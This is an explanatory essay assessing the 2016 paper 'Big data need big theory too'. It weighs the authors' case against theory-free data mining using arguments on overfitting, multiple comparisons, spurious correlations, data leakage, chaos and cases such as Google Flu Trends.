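# "Big data need big theory too" (2016): Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield on the limits of data without theory

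## The paper and its standard for a scientific theory

"Big data" is a loose name for datasets too large for anyone to read through, and for the practice of using computers to look for patterns in them. In biology, the typical case is a collection of thousands of people's genomes, or complete genetic sequences, which researchers search for genes associated with a disease. In *Big data need big theory too*, Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016) argued that this kind of search cannot replace theory, least of all in biology and medicine. They opposed what they called "blind" big data, the collecting and mining of large datasets without a theory to determine which data matter. Part of their case concerns correlations that arise by chance, and another part, drawn from physics, concerns systems in which tiny differences grow. They first set out a view of what a scientific theory is, and that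 view has problems of its own.

### Authors, occasion and target

Peter Coveney is a physical chemist who directs the Centre for Computational Science at University College London. Edward Dougherty is an engineer at Texas A&M University who works on genomics. Roger Highfield, a science writer, was director of external affairs at the Science Museum in London and had already written two popular books with Coveney. Coveney wrote on the museum's blog, in *Big Data needs Big Theory too*, that the paper grew out of a presentation at two meetings earlier in 2016. One was in Santa Fe, New Mexico, and the other was a Solvay workshop in Brussels, held from 19 to 21 April according to UvA Computational Science's *Solvay Workshop "Bridging the gaps at the PCB interface"*. Coveney and Dougherty published a popular version in The Conversation the same month as the paper, quoting Highfield. Other outlets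 reprinted it, including Live Science, as *Designer Medicine Needs More Than Big Data, It Needs New Science*.

The workshop was about multiscale modelling, and the Royal Society's journal published the paper in a themed issue on the subject. Multiscale modelling links equations that describe matter at different scales, so that a chemist could, for example, work out how tough a plastic will be from its molecules. This work, Coveney's speciality, is slow and expensive. Machine learning looks like a way round it, since a program can correlate the small scale directly with the large one without modelling the physics in between.

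Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield set out to refute a claim that Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired, made in his 2008 essay "The End of Theory: The Data Deluge Makes the Scientific Method Obsolete". Sætra (2018), in *Science as a Vocation in the Era of Big Data*, quotes the essay's best-known line: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". Anderson's model was Google, which ranked web pages by the links between them without trying to understand what the pages were about. He thought biology could work the same way. In a radio interview about the essay, WNYC Studios' *Search and Destroy*, he pointed to the biologist Craig Venter, who was sequencing the genes in buckets of sea water. A new species showed up in the data as a statistical blip, and nobody needed to know what the creature looked like or how it lived.

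In the same interview, Anderson partly retracted his claim. He asked the presenter to delete the word "obsolete", blamed it on magazines' habit of exaggerating headlines, and described data-first science as an extra tool, like a telescope. Anderson had also cited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that scientists can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denied saying this, called it silly, and reported that Anderson had later told him "I was going for a reaction."

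So by 2016 the essay was easy to criticize, but Coveney did have real practices in mind. In *Popper Versus Bacon*, Coveney (2015) had complained that most people in modern biology and medicine do not even try to think in theoretical terms. His example was a computer system for choosing HIV drugs, which matches the sequence of a patient's virus against a database of earlier patients and recommends whatever the nearest group received. That is a fair example of what he objects to, but his claim about "most people" rests on little more than his own experience.

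Norvig's position is harder to answer than Anderson's. He agrees that nobody uses data without some theory, since even predicting the next coin toss from the last thousand assumes that the future will resemble the past. But he suspects that biology is too messy for laws as short as F = ma, and that theories in such fields will be complex models estimated from a great deal of data. Coveney and his co-authors, who want researchers to find "the laws of biology", never address this milder position.

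### Fitted models and mechanistic models

A machine learning model is a program whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, come from fitting examples. Suppose each example pairs a patient's measurements, xᵢ, with an outcome, yᵢ. The researcher picks a flexible formula f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, and a measure of how badly it does on the n examples, such as the average squared error:

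L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

The program starts from arbitrary parameters, works out which small change to each would lower L, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. In a neural network, the formula consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighted by the strengths of its connections, and passes on a result. Those strengths are the parameters. The researcher then tests the finished model on examples held back from the fitting. No parameter has to stand for anything in the patient, which is why Coveney and colleagues complain that these methods, however deep, "merely fit curves to existing data".

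A mechanistic model is a mathematical model whose terms do stand for parts and processes of the system. In the standard textbook model of an epidemic, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

where S is the number of people still susceptible, N the whole population, β the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on, and γ the rate of recovery. Epidemiologists usually get β and γ by fitting them to case counts, so fitting is not what separates the two kinds of model. Coveney himself recommends it: measure how a set of proteins varies over time, then infer the most likely parameters of the equations. The difference is that β means something outside the equation. If closing schools would halve the contacts between people, a modeller can halve β and recompute, with no data from any earlier closure. The answer will be as good as the equation is.

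Getting a good equation is the hard part. In *Perspective*, a survey of method, the biomedical engineer Voit (2019) describes the "correspondence rules" that translate each biological component into mathematics and back. He thinks the greatest risk in this translation is simplification, when the modeller discards details that seem not to matter. But he also gives a good example of why the effort is worthwhile. Data on malaria parasites implied growth rates that were biologically impossible. His group guessed that many infected red blood cells leave the circulation, so blood samples miss them, and a model that included this guess could account for the data. A curve fitted to the blood counts alone would have reproduced the impossible growth.

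### Bacon, Galileo and the four conditions

Coveney and colleagues justify their preference with a short history of science. They begin with Francis Bacon, who in 1620 compared men of experiment to ants, which only collect, and men of dogma to spiders, which spin webs out of their own substance. He preferred the bee, which gathers material from flowers and then transforms it. Bacon also thought that experience should come from planned experiment, and dismissed "groping, as of men in the dark". Coveney and colleagues take from him the rule that reason has to guide the collection of data.

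From Galileo they take the form a theory should have. In *Two New Sciences* (1638) Galileo declined to discuss why falling bodies accelerate, dismissed the philosophers' opinions on it as fantasies, and set out to describe the motion mathematically. Newton did the same with gravity half a century later: he gave the law of the force and framed no hypotheses about its cause. Quantum mechanics then took physics to a place where nobody can picture what the equations describe, which left successful prediction as the only test of a theory. An acceptable theory, on this account, has to meet four conditions:

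1. It takes the form of a mathematical model.
2. It specifies precisely how its terms relate to measurements.
3. It has produced quantitative predictions of future observations, and experimenters have made the measurements to go with them.
4. A rigorous statistical analysis of how well the two agree supports accepting it.

To be useful, a theory must also give its predictions before the event, in time for someone to act on them.

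Much of this standard comes from Dougherty, whose *On the Epistemological Crisis in Genomics* (2008) had already rested scientific knowledge on an "experimental-mathematical duality". Coveney's own scheme in 2015 was simpler. He contrasted Karl Popper, for whom scientists propose a theory and then try to refute it, with Bacon, whom he presented as the model for people who just collect data. By 2016 the criticism was instead that data mining is "pre-Baconian". The reason, Coveney and Highfield explained in Chemistry World's *Huge datasets will become a big distraction if we neglect scientific methods*, was that even Bacon valued concepts. Voit still reads Bacon the older way, as someone who wanted observations to dictate the question.

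Whether anyone gathers data blindly matters more than who is right about Bacon. The 100,000 Genomes Project, a British programme that Coveney expected to be "overwhelmingly Baconian", sequenced people with diseases, and choosing them was already a decision about which data matter. Sætra argues more generally that observations always involve some theory. Data gathering can therefore be more or less blind, and the useful criticism is that a given project has too little theory for the question it is meant to answer.

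### A neural network for cement

Coveney had once built the kind of model he was now criticising. Oil companies pump cement slurry down their wells, and it has to stay liquid until it is in place. The time it stays liquid, called the thickening time, varies from batch to batch as the powder ages or picks up contaminants, so a recipe that worked with one batch can fail with the next. In *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Predict the Quality and Performance of Oil-Field Cements* (1996), Coveney, Fletcher and Hughes trained neural networks to predict the thickening time from the dry powder's infrared spectrum, a record of how it reflects infrared light at each wavelength. The predictions had an uncertainty of under 10 percent, and the method was used commercially as a quality check.

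The network looks like an acceptable scientific theory of cement by the letter of the 2016 standard, which has four conditions. It is a mathematical function from spectrum to time. Its input is an instrument reading and its output is something a laboratory can measure with a clock, so both are tied directly to measurement. It gives a quantitative prediction for each new batch of cement before the slurry goes down the well, and someone can check that prediction. The inventors reported an error margin, and anyone can do a statistical analysis of a long run of batches as rigorously as they like.

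Coveney and colleagues disagree, writing that the work has not brought anyone "one iota closer to understanding what mechanisms are at play". The condition about measurement could perhaps exclude the network, if "terms" includes its thousands of connection strengths, which correspond to nothing anyone measures. But nobody directly measures the wave function of quantum mechanics either. Dougherty had also ruled out this objection in *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification*, which requires only that the rules tying a model to observation attach to the conclusions drawn from it, not to its general principles. That paper is about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories after fitting to examples, and it explains how a fitted model can count as scientific knowledge.

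In *Has medicine neglected theory in favour of big data?*, Coveney says that designing new kinds of cement requires understanding the mechanisms. That means a theory should still work for materials unlike any in the training data. This requirement is reasonable, and the cement network probably fails it, but it isn't among the four conditions. It would have to be added as a fifth, and the argument would then depend on whether fitted models can predict beyond their examples. Experiments would have to settle that, because a definition of science can't.

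### Causes and mechanisms

Coveney and colleagues praise Galileo and Newton for leaving causes alone, and write in their historical section that "Causality is not part of science". It is odd, then, for them to ask for mechanisms a few pages later, where they object that machine learning gives no structural explanation of the correlations it finds and call for "mechanistic theories explaining how living systems work".

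The best reply is that by "mechanism" they mean mathematical structure. Newton could not say what gravity is, but his law relates it to masses and distances, and the same law applies to an apple and the moon. A model of a cell could likewise be mechanistic if its equations had terms for the proteins and the rates at which they act on one another, even if it did not explain what those interactions really are. This fits Dougherty's earlier work. Dougherty and Bittner (2010), in *Causality, Randomness, Intelligibility, and the Epistemology of the Cell*, argue that everyday intuition is inadequate for science and that theories therefore have to be mathematical. On that reading, understanding a cell means having the right equations for it and does not require an intuitive picture of how its parts work.

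This account is mostly adequate, but it doesn't quite cover medicine. A neural network has mathematical structure too, so the structure that Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield want must match the system's own. They want this match because doctors intervene. The paper's leading example of a useful prediction is one that changes what happens to a patient. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know what each would do if given, which is a causal question even if it isn't about the essence of anything. Coveney seems to accept this elsewhere. In his 2015 talk he objects to people who confuse correlation with causation and says he shares the outlook of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist best known for a mathematics of cause and effect. The paper's line about causality is better read as a rejection of metaphysics, because taken literally it would remove the strongest reason for preferring mechanistic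 models.

### Is evolutionary theory "pre-Galilean"?

The standard is harder to apply to Darwin's theory. Coveney and colleagues call evolutionary theory "pre-Galilean". They say that it mostly explains things after they have happened, that it is not a mathematical description of what organisms do, and that its explanations "do not count as science in the modern sense". Yet on the same page they say that theory abounds in evolutionary biology, acknowledge considerable mathematical work on population dynamics, and cite the Hardy–Weinberg law.

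That law meets all four conditions. Suppose a gene comes in two variants, with frequencies p and q adding up to 1. If parents pair at random, and selection, mutation, migration and chance have no effect, then in the next generation a fraction p² will carry two copies of the first variant, 2pq one of each, and q² two copies of the second. With q at 0.1, that makes 81, 18 and 1 percent. Geneticists can count the carriers in a sample and test the fit with routine statistics. Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield report that the ecologist Robert May called the law biology's equivalent of Newton's first law. The comparison is apt, because a population's departure from these proportions reveals selection or some other disturbance, just as a body's departure from a straight line reveals a force. By the early 1930s Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had built a mathematical theory of such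 disturbances. The paper's own reference list includes a predictive model of the fitness of influenza strains.

As a description of the field, "pre-Galilean" is wrong. It is more defensible to say that biologists can rarely predict the large events of evolution, such as which lineage will come to live in colonies with sterile workers, and that they still argue over why this happened where it did. But that does not establish that their explanations are not science. Voit cites Kelley and Scott, who object to complete insistence on falsifiability because it would mark Darwin's theory as nonscientific. Coveney and his co-authors apply a similar rule and accept that result. Voit's alternative is to admit that biology has almost no general laws and that much of its reasoning is "abduction", inference to the most plausible explanation of what people have observed, with no guarantee that it is true.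 Even Anderson, in the WNYC interview, listed Darwin's theories beside Newton's laws and quantum mechanics as explanations with predictive power. Coveney and his co-authors defend theory, but their standard, read literally, accepts the cement network and excludes most of *On the Origin of Species*.

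## Overfitting and chance correlations

Coveney and colleagues argue that machine learning needs far more data than its enthusiasts expect, and that many of the correlations it finds are false positives. These statistical claims do not depend on any definition of science, and because they are largely about counting, they can be tested with arithmetic.

### Why big data can be "tiny"

Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield write that in biology and medicine, "big data are actually tiny relative to the complexity of systems". They attribute this to the curse of dimensionality, in which the amount of data needed to cover the possible cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. If a researcher divides the range of every variable into ten intervals, d variables give 10^d cells. Two variables give 100 cells, and ten give ten billion, more than one for every person alive. Human beings have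 about 20,000 genes. Even if each gene could only be "high" or "low", 33 of them would allow 8.6 billion combinations, and the number for all 20,000 is about 6,000 digits long. A database of 100,000 genomes, or even of everyone's genome, would contain almost none of these combinations.

The arithmetic is right, but the problem is intractable only if neighbouring cells can be unrelated. If the outcome is a sum of separate contributions from ten variables, the researcher has to estimate 91 numbers (nine for each variable and a starting level) instead of ten billion. Coveney and his co-authors accept that the curse of dimensionality can be overcome, and they credit theory with overcoming it in the search for the Higgs boson, where physicists knew what to look for in petabytes of collision data. The disagreement is therefore about how specific an assumption has to be before it helps.

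### Overfitting, peaking and small samples

A model overfits when it matches its training data, including chance patterns, so closely that it predicts new data less well. Among 100 patients, those who did badly may happen to share an irrelevant trait, and a flexible model will use that trait to make predictions. The peaking problem appears when researchers keep adding variables without adding patients. Predictions improve, reach a peak and then get worse, because the model has more and more parameters to estimate from the same patients.

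There is an exact formula for a simple case. Take a weighted sum of p variables and choose the weights that minimise the squared error on n patients. If the variables follow bell curves and the sum includes everything that matters, the expected squared error on new patients is

σ² (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

where σ² is the error that would remain with perfect weights. With 100 patients, using ten variables raises the error by 11 percent, using fifty doubles it, and using ninety multiplies it by eleven. If only the first few variables carry any information, the rest do nothing but harm.

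Small samples also make it hard to know how good a model is, a problem in which Dougherty specialises. The paper claims that accurate "distribution-free" error estimates, which hold whatever the population looks like, are usually impossible in small samples. If a researcher tests a finished classifier on m patients held back from the fitting, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is within √(3.7/(2m)) of the measured one. For 20 patients, that is 30 percentage points either way, which is nearly useless. For 10,000 patients, it is 1.4 points. Dougherty is right about small samples, but the guarantee does not depend on the number of variables. With enough patients, anyone can measure how well a model predicts for similar people, however complicated the model is.

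Researchers who cannot spare patients for a separate test usually cross-validate. They split the data into, say, five parts, fit the model on four, test it on the fifth, and rotate. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 datasets to check the error bars that people routinely attach to such results. Intervals that should have covered the right value 95 percent of the time did so only 55 percent of the time. A more cautious formula raised this to about 87 percent, but it is not standard practice. The median dataset had about 1,900 rows, so the overconfidence is not confined to tiny studies.

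### Twenty thousand genes and a hundred patients

The multiple comparisons problem is that when researchers test many variables, chance correlations can outnumber real ones. Suppose researchers measure 20,000 genes in 100 patients and test each gene for a correlation with the severity of a disease. They count a gene as a hit if p is below 0.01, meaning that a gene with no link would show so strong a correlation less than 1 percent of the time. If 50 genes have a real link and the study has 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting each real link, it will find about 40 of them. It will also produce about 200 false hits, 1 percent of the other 19,950 genes, so about five out of six hits will be false.

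The two standard defences against chance correlations are a Bonferroni threshold and replication. The threshold is the acceptable risk of error divided by the number of tests, which here is 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. Replication means testing the 240 hits again in new patients.

| Procedure | Patients | Real links found | False hits expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.01 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| p below 0.01, then again in new patients | 100 + 100 | 32 | 2 |
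| Bonferroni threshold | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Bonferroni threshold | 260 | 40 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni correction removes the false positives, but with only 100 patients it also removes most of the true ones. With 260 patients, it keeps the true ones.

More data can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether it comes from more patients or more genes. Measuring another 20,000 irrelevant genes would add another 200 chance hits. Recruiting more patients shrinks the chance correlations, whose typical size is about 1/√n for n patients. With 100 patients that is 0.1, and the largest of 20,000 chance correlations will be around 0.4. The real correlations in this example are about 0.33, so the gene at the top of the list may well be a fluke. With 10,000 patients the largest chance correlation falls to about 0.04, while the real ones stay at about 0.33. There would still be 200 chance hits at p below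 0.01, because smaller correlations now pass the test, but they would be easy to tell from the real ones.

The paper presents multiple comparisons as part of the curse of dimensionality, which makes the problem sound worse than it is. Testing two million variables instead of 20,000 would make the Bonferroni threshold a hundred times stricter, but would raise the number of patients needed only from 260 to about 345. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, and would grow exponentially only if the analysis allowed unrestricted interactions among many genes. Genomics more often needs so many people because the correlations are weak. For a real correlation of 0.01, the same calculation for 20,000 genes gives about 300,000 patients, so the paper's warning about underestimated data needs is fair in such cases.

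Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, question the 1/√n rule, which assumes that observations are independent and have finite spread. They argue that complex systems often violate both conditions. Where rare extremes dominate, uncertainty can fall so slowly that halving it takes 256 times as much data. This can happen with some averages, but a gene study can avoid it by replacing each measurement with its rank. As long as the patients are independent of one another, chance correlations between ranks have a typical size of 1/√(n − 1) whatever the distribution.

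A skewed sample is harder to correct. Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid (2019), in *A Reflection on Learning from Data*, describe the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's proof that the error in an estimated population average is the product of three terms, for data quality, data quantity and the difficulty of the problem. If quality is poor, extra data mostly make people surer of a wrong answer. Succi and Coveney conclude from Meng's proof that reliable inference needs more than half of all the data. This is much too strong as a general rule, because a properly random sample of a thousand voters is informative about a whole country.

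### Patterns that have to exist

Calude and Longo's *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016) offers what looks like a stronger argument, a mathematical proof that large datasets must contain meaningless regularities. "Big data need big theory too" does not cite it, though it had appeared eight months earlier. Coveney's later papers rely on it, and Succi and Coveney say it proves that the ratio of true to false correlations is "a very steeply decreasing function of data size".

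The simplest case is a party of six people, which always includes three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers. One guest, Ann, either knows or does not know each of the other five, so at least three of them stand in the same relation to her. Suppose she knows Bob, Carol and Dan. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ann are three mutual acquaintances. If no two do, Bob, Carol and Dan are three mutual strangers. If Ann knows none of the three, the same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped. Five people are not enough, because if they sit round a table and each knows only the two neighbours, neither kind of trio exists.

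Ramsey's theorem extends this to groups of any size and any number of relations. For any pattern size, every large enough dataset contains a pattern of that size, whatever the data are about. A related theorem by van der Waerden covers sequences. For example, every string of nine zeros and ones contains three equal digits at equal spacing, though some strings of eight, such as 01100110, do not. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data. Since patterns of this kind appear in all sufficiently large datasets, including random ones, finding one does not justify a prediction. They also use the result that almost all long strings of digits are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. From this they infer that most correlations are spurious, and that "Too much information tends to behave like very little information."

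The theorems are correct, but that conclusion does not follow from them. Ramsey's theorem is about a subset that someone picks out after looking at the data. Among a million people, it guarantees a group of about ten who all know each other or are all strangers. If coin tosses decided who knew whom, the largest such group would have only about 33. Longo acknowledged in *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017) that the dataset required for a pattern of useful length is "huge". A geneticist who correlates one gene with one disease uses all the patients, and if there is no link, the theorem does not prevent the correlation from shrinking towards zero as the number of patients grows.

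The result about incompressible strings has a different weakness, since it counts every possible dataset equally, as if coin tosses had produced the data. Yet Calude and Longo themselves cite an average compression of files to about 86 percent of their length, and calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits would shrink that much with a probability below 10⁻⁸². Ordinary files evidently have a structure that random strings lack. The result also doesn't address the share of false correlations within a given database, which Succi and Coveney's ratio would need.

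In *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, Pawliuk and Waddell (2017) tried to measure how much of the pattern in real data is unavoidable. They used a 1959 theorem by Goodman, which applies to any large group in which every pair is either linked or unlinked. At least about a quarter of all trios must be uniform, with all three pairs linked or all three unlinked. Pawliuk and Waddell linked two members of the 1984 US Congress if the number of roll calls, out of 16, on which their votes differed was within a chosen limit. The lowest uniform share across the limits they tried was 27.1 percent, against a forced minimum of 24.8 percent. In a network of 214 countries and their main trading partners, the share was 85.0 percent, against a minimum of 24.7 percent. Although this share was far above the minimum, their test could not distinguish the trade network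 from a random one (p = 0.249).

The trade result shows that the forced minimum is a poor benchmark. Only 6 percent of the pairs of countries had a link, so about 83 percent of trios would be uniform in a random network with as many links, nearly all of them unlinked. But trios of mutual trading partners were roughly ten times as common as expected by chance. An ordinary comparison with random data reveals this structure, which the Ramsey benchmark misses. The forced share also levels off at a quarter as the data grow, which is too small to call a deluge. Pawliuk (2018), in *Ramsey Theory and Big Data*, proposed the more useful question of what percentage of all possible datasets of each size contain a given pattern.

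Experience with machine learning also goes against the idea that learning gets worse as data accumulate. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, review the "scaling laws" of neural networks, in which the error on test data typically falls as a power of the number of training examples, towards a floor. The gains can be slow. Hammoudeh and colleagues compare an image-recognition accuracy of 76 percent from one million pictures with 79 percent from 300 million, though the models differed. They also mention cases where adding poor-quality data did harm. More data usually still helps, but the diminishing returns are a good reason to think before collecting it.

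### Networks that fit their data exactly

Very large neural networks complicate the 2016 argument because they often fit their training data perfectly, noise included, and still predict well. Researchers call this "benign overfitting". Also in 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks could fit completely random labels, but the same kind of network predicted well when trained on real labels. So the ability to memorise noise does not by itself make a model bad at prediction.

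Lavie and colleagues fit a sum of p polynomials of increasing degree to n noisy points from a smooth S-shaped curve. As p grows, the error on new points falls and then rises, as peaking predicts, reaching its maximum when p equals n. At that point only one combination of the polynomials passes through all the points, and it has to swing wildly to do so. When p exceeds n, the error falls again, which is why the phenomenon is called double descent. Infinitely many combinations now fit the data exactly, and the usual fitting procedure, started from zero, arrives at the one with the smallest coefficients. Because of how these polynomials are scaled, high degrees need large coefficients. The procedure therefore fits as much of the data as it can with the low-degree polynomials and uses the others sparingly, to absorb the noise.

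Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the general explanation. A model can be as flexible as anyone likes if it has a soft preference for simple solutions, which it abandons only when the data require it. Wilson tested a 15th-degree polynomial with an increasing penalty on its higher terms, and it did as well as or better than both a plain 15th-degree and a 2nd-degree one at every sample size tried. The mathematics is decades old. If K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the fitted model, then with probability at least 1 − δ

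error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where "error" is the fraction of wrong answers. The number of parameters is absent, and what counts is how far the finished model can be compressed. Wilson reports a guarantee of this type that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6 percent of the images in a standard collection. This also answers the counting of cells and strings, because real data are compressible and large networks tend towards compressible solutions. Succi and Coveney had come part of the way in 2018, when they suspected "without proof" that machine learning succeeds because many different sets of weights work about equally well.

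None of this helps a study of 100 patients. For a model that compresses to 1,000 bits, the last term of the formula, at 95 percent confidence, is 0.06 with 100,000 patients but 1.9 with 100, which guarantees nothing. Double descent does not help either. If the 20,000 genes varied independently and equally, the smallest-coefficient solution would retain on average only 100/20,000 of the signal, or half a percent. Real genes vary together, which improves the result by an amount that depends on the data. Coveney and his co-authors were wrong to treat complexity as dangerous in itself, but they were right about complex models in the kind of study they mostly had in mind, with few patients and many variables.

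### Data leakage

The best recent evidence for Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield's distrust of published results concerns a more mundane failure called data leakage. It occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, so the test no longer measures how well the model predicts new cases. In the gene example, a researcher might pick the most promising genes using all 100 patients and only then set 20 aside for testing. A gene chosen for a chance correlation of 0.4 across the whole group will tend to show a similar correlation in those 20, and the model will seem to work.

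By May 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's running survey at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had counted 648 papers affected by leakage in 30 fields. In one genomics review, 23 of 41 papers used the training and test data together to select variables. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the survey's total a vast underestimate, because reviewers who look for leakage often find it in most of the studies they sample. Later reviews have found similar rates. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026) found that 25 studies (62.5 percent) had selected variables or filled in missing values before splitting the data.

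Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and found leakage in about 65 percent of the published work. The median best accuracy was 97 percent with leakage and 86 percent without. Many researchers had cut each person's recording into short segments and divided these between training and test data, so a model could score well by recognising the person. On recordings from 28 people, one model reached 97 percent accuracy when Racz and Csukly split the data this way, but 65 percent when they kept each person's segments together. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites a similar fall with brain scans, from 94 percent to 66 percent.

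Some fields appear to do better, and some leaks have little effect. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, another 2026 review, rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk, though it had to rely on what the papers reported. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found that choosing variables before splitting the data added an average of 1.9 points to a score out of 100, while rescaling all the data together added almost nothing. Roth found that leaky variable selection did negligible harm in typical datasets but added about 1.8 points when there were many variables relative to cases. It added nearly nine points in Racz and Csukly's groups of 28 to 84 people, with about 400 variables. Roth also found that reporting the best of several random starts no longer inflated scores once datasets reached 5,000 cases.

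Leakage thus does most damage where Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield would expect it, but researchers can prevent it without a theory of schizophrenia. They have to split the patients into training and test sets before they do anything else, and test the result on new patients. They do need to know enough about their subject to tell which cases are separate, since two slices of one brain come from the same patient.

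## Nonlinearity, chaos and prediction beyond the data

A model can pass a test on new patients and still fail on patients of a different kind, because the usual test draws its cases from the same population as the training data. Coveney and colleagues write more broadly that machine learning may be able to interpolate, or predict between cases like those in the training data, but not extrapolate, or predict beyond them. They think even interpolation can go wrong in complex systems.

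### Three landscapes

They illustrate the claim with three "landscapes", each of which plots an outcome, such as the potency of a drug, as height against two variables. One is smooth, one is fractal (its bumps have smaller bumps on them), and one is flat except for a few sharp holes. According to the caption, extrapolation is unreliable on all three, while interpolation is "hazardous" only on the fractal and flat ones. When the landscape is smooth and there are few variables, machine learning should do well within the region the training data cover.

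Rough functions take more data to interpolate accurately than smooth ones. When straight lines join measured points on a smooth curve, the error between the points falls with the square of their spacing, so cutting it tenfold takes about three times as many points. On a jagged curve, such as the path of a randomly jostled particle, the error falls only with the square root of the spacing, so the same improvement takes a hundred times as many. For surfaces, which have two variables, the factors are 10 for smooth ones and 10,000 for jagged ones.

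Coveney and colleagues compare the flat landscape to a golf course, where heights measured at random points are unlikely to reveal the holes. A hole is 10.8 cm wide, so 18 of them cover 0.165 square metres, or about 3 ten-millionths of a 50-hectare course. A surveyor would need about 3 million random points to expect to hit one hole, and about 190 million to find all 18.

The image works, but the surveyor fails because they know nothing about golf. Someone who knows that holes are always on greens, and that greens take up perhaps 2 percent of the course, needs to sample only about 60,000 points per hit. That knowledge could come from a theory of golf courses or from a program fitted to maps of a thousand other courses. A mechanistic model would have no advantage here unless its equations determined where the holes were.

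The line between interpolation and extrapolation is also less clear with many variables than with two. In the earlier example of 20,000 genes measured in 100 patients, the next patient has a 2 in 101 chance of having the highest or lowest level so far of any one gene, and so will on average fall outside the earlier range for about 400 genes. By a strict definition, nearly every prediction in genomics is therefore an extrapolation, including the ones that succeed. A new case's differences matter only if they affect the outcome, and the ranges of the variables don't show whether they do.

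### Chaos limits theories too

Coveney and colleagues also complain that researchers neglect chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) is enough to produce it. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225, and the sequence never settles into a repeating pattern.

If x is written as sin²(πθ), each step doubles θ, along with any error in it, because 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ). Hosni and Vulpiani (2020), in *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models*, analyse this doubling rule, under which a small initial error is 2^t times as large after t steps. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so an error of one millionth makes the forecast useless in about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

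The forecast fails even though the forecaster knows the rule exactly. Chaos therefore limits mechanistic models too, and is not by itself a reason to prefer theory to data. This particular rule is even easy to learn from data, because plotting each value against the one before it gives points on a parabola, which three exact observations determine. Learning to predict 20 steps ahead in a single jump is much harder, because the curve relating the first value to the last has 524,288 peaks.

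*Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (Sanjuán, 2020) describes a more realistic case, a chaotic equation that physicists use to study turbulence. A program trained only on the system's past behaviour predicted it for about eight Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. Combining the program with a conventional physics-based model extended the prediction to twelve.

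The crudest kind of data-driven forecasting looks for a past state like the present one and predicts whatever came next. It faces a different obstacle, which is that close matches can be too rare to find. *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017), which cites the 2016 paper with approval, reports how much history this method needs in a simplified climate model. When the system had about three effective dimensions, finding a match to within 1 percent took roughly a hundred past states. With between six and seven, it took at least a billion. Hosni and Vulpiani attribute the difficulty to this scarcity of matches, another case of the curse of dimensionality, rather than to chaos. Tides are also chaotic, but past records predict them well because few variables matter.

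### Google Flu Trends

The paper's example of failed extrapolation is Google Flu Trends, a service that used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. Its developers had selected, from 50 million common queries, the ones that best tracked the official figures. Declan Butler reported in Nature that its estimate of the national peak in the winter of 2012–13 was almost double the official one. David Lazer and colleagues found in "The Parable of Google Flu" (2014) that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

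Coveney and colleagues treat the failure of Google Flu Trends as a warning about going beyond the range of existing data, but flu levels outside that range were probably not the main problem. Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search service had altered what people typed, so the old link between searches and illness no longer held. Some of the chosen queries had also tracked winter more than flu, and Flu Trends had already missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu, which came in spring.

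A theory of how flu spreads would not have revealed a change to a search engine. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from older official reports beat Google's estimates, and that combining the two did better still. So the search data were useful, but Google needed to keep checking them against official figures and refitting the model.

### Drug molecules and protein structures

Drug discovery is a better example for the paper. Coveney and colleagues warn that learning from known drugs is liable to fail because a tiny change to a molecule can greatly alter its potency. An activity cliff is a pair of nearly identical molecules with very different potency against the same target. In "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs" (2022), van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni tested 24 machine learning methods on molecules aimed at 30 targets, counting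 a tenfold difference in potency between very similar molecules as a cliff. The methods generally made larger errors on cliff molecules than on the rest. Deep neural networks did worse than simpler methods that used chemists' descriptions of the molecules.

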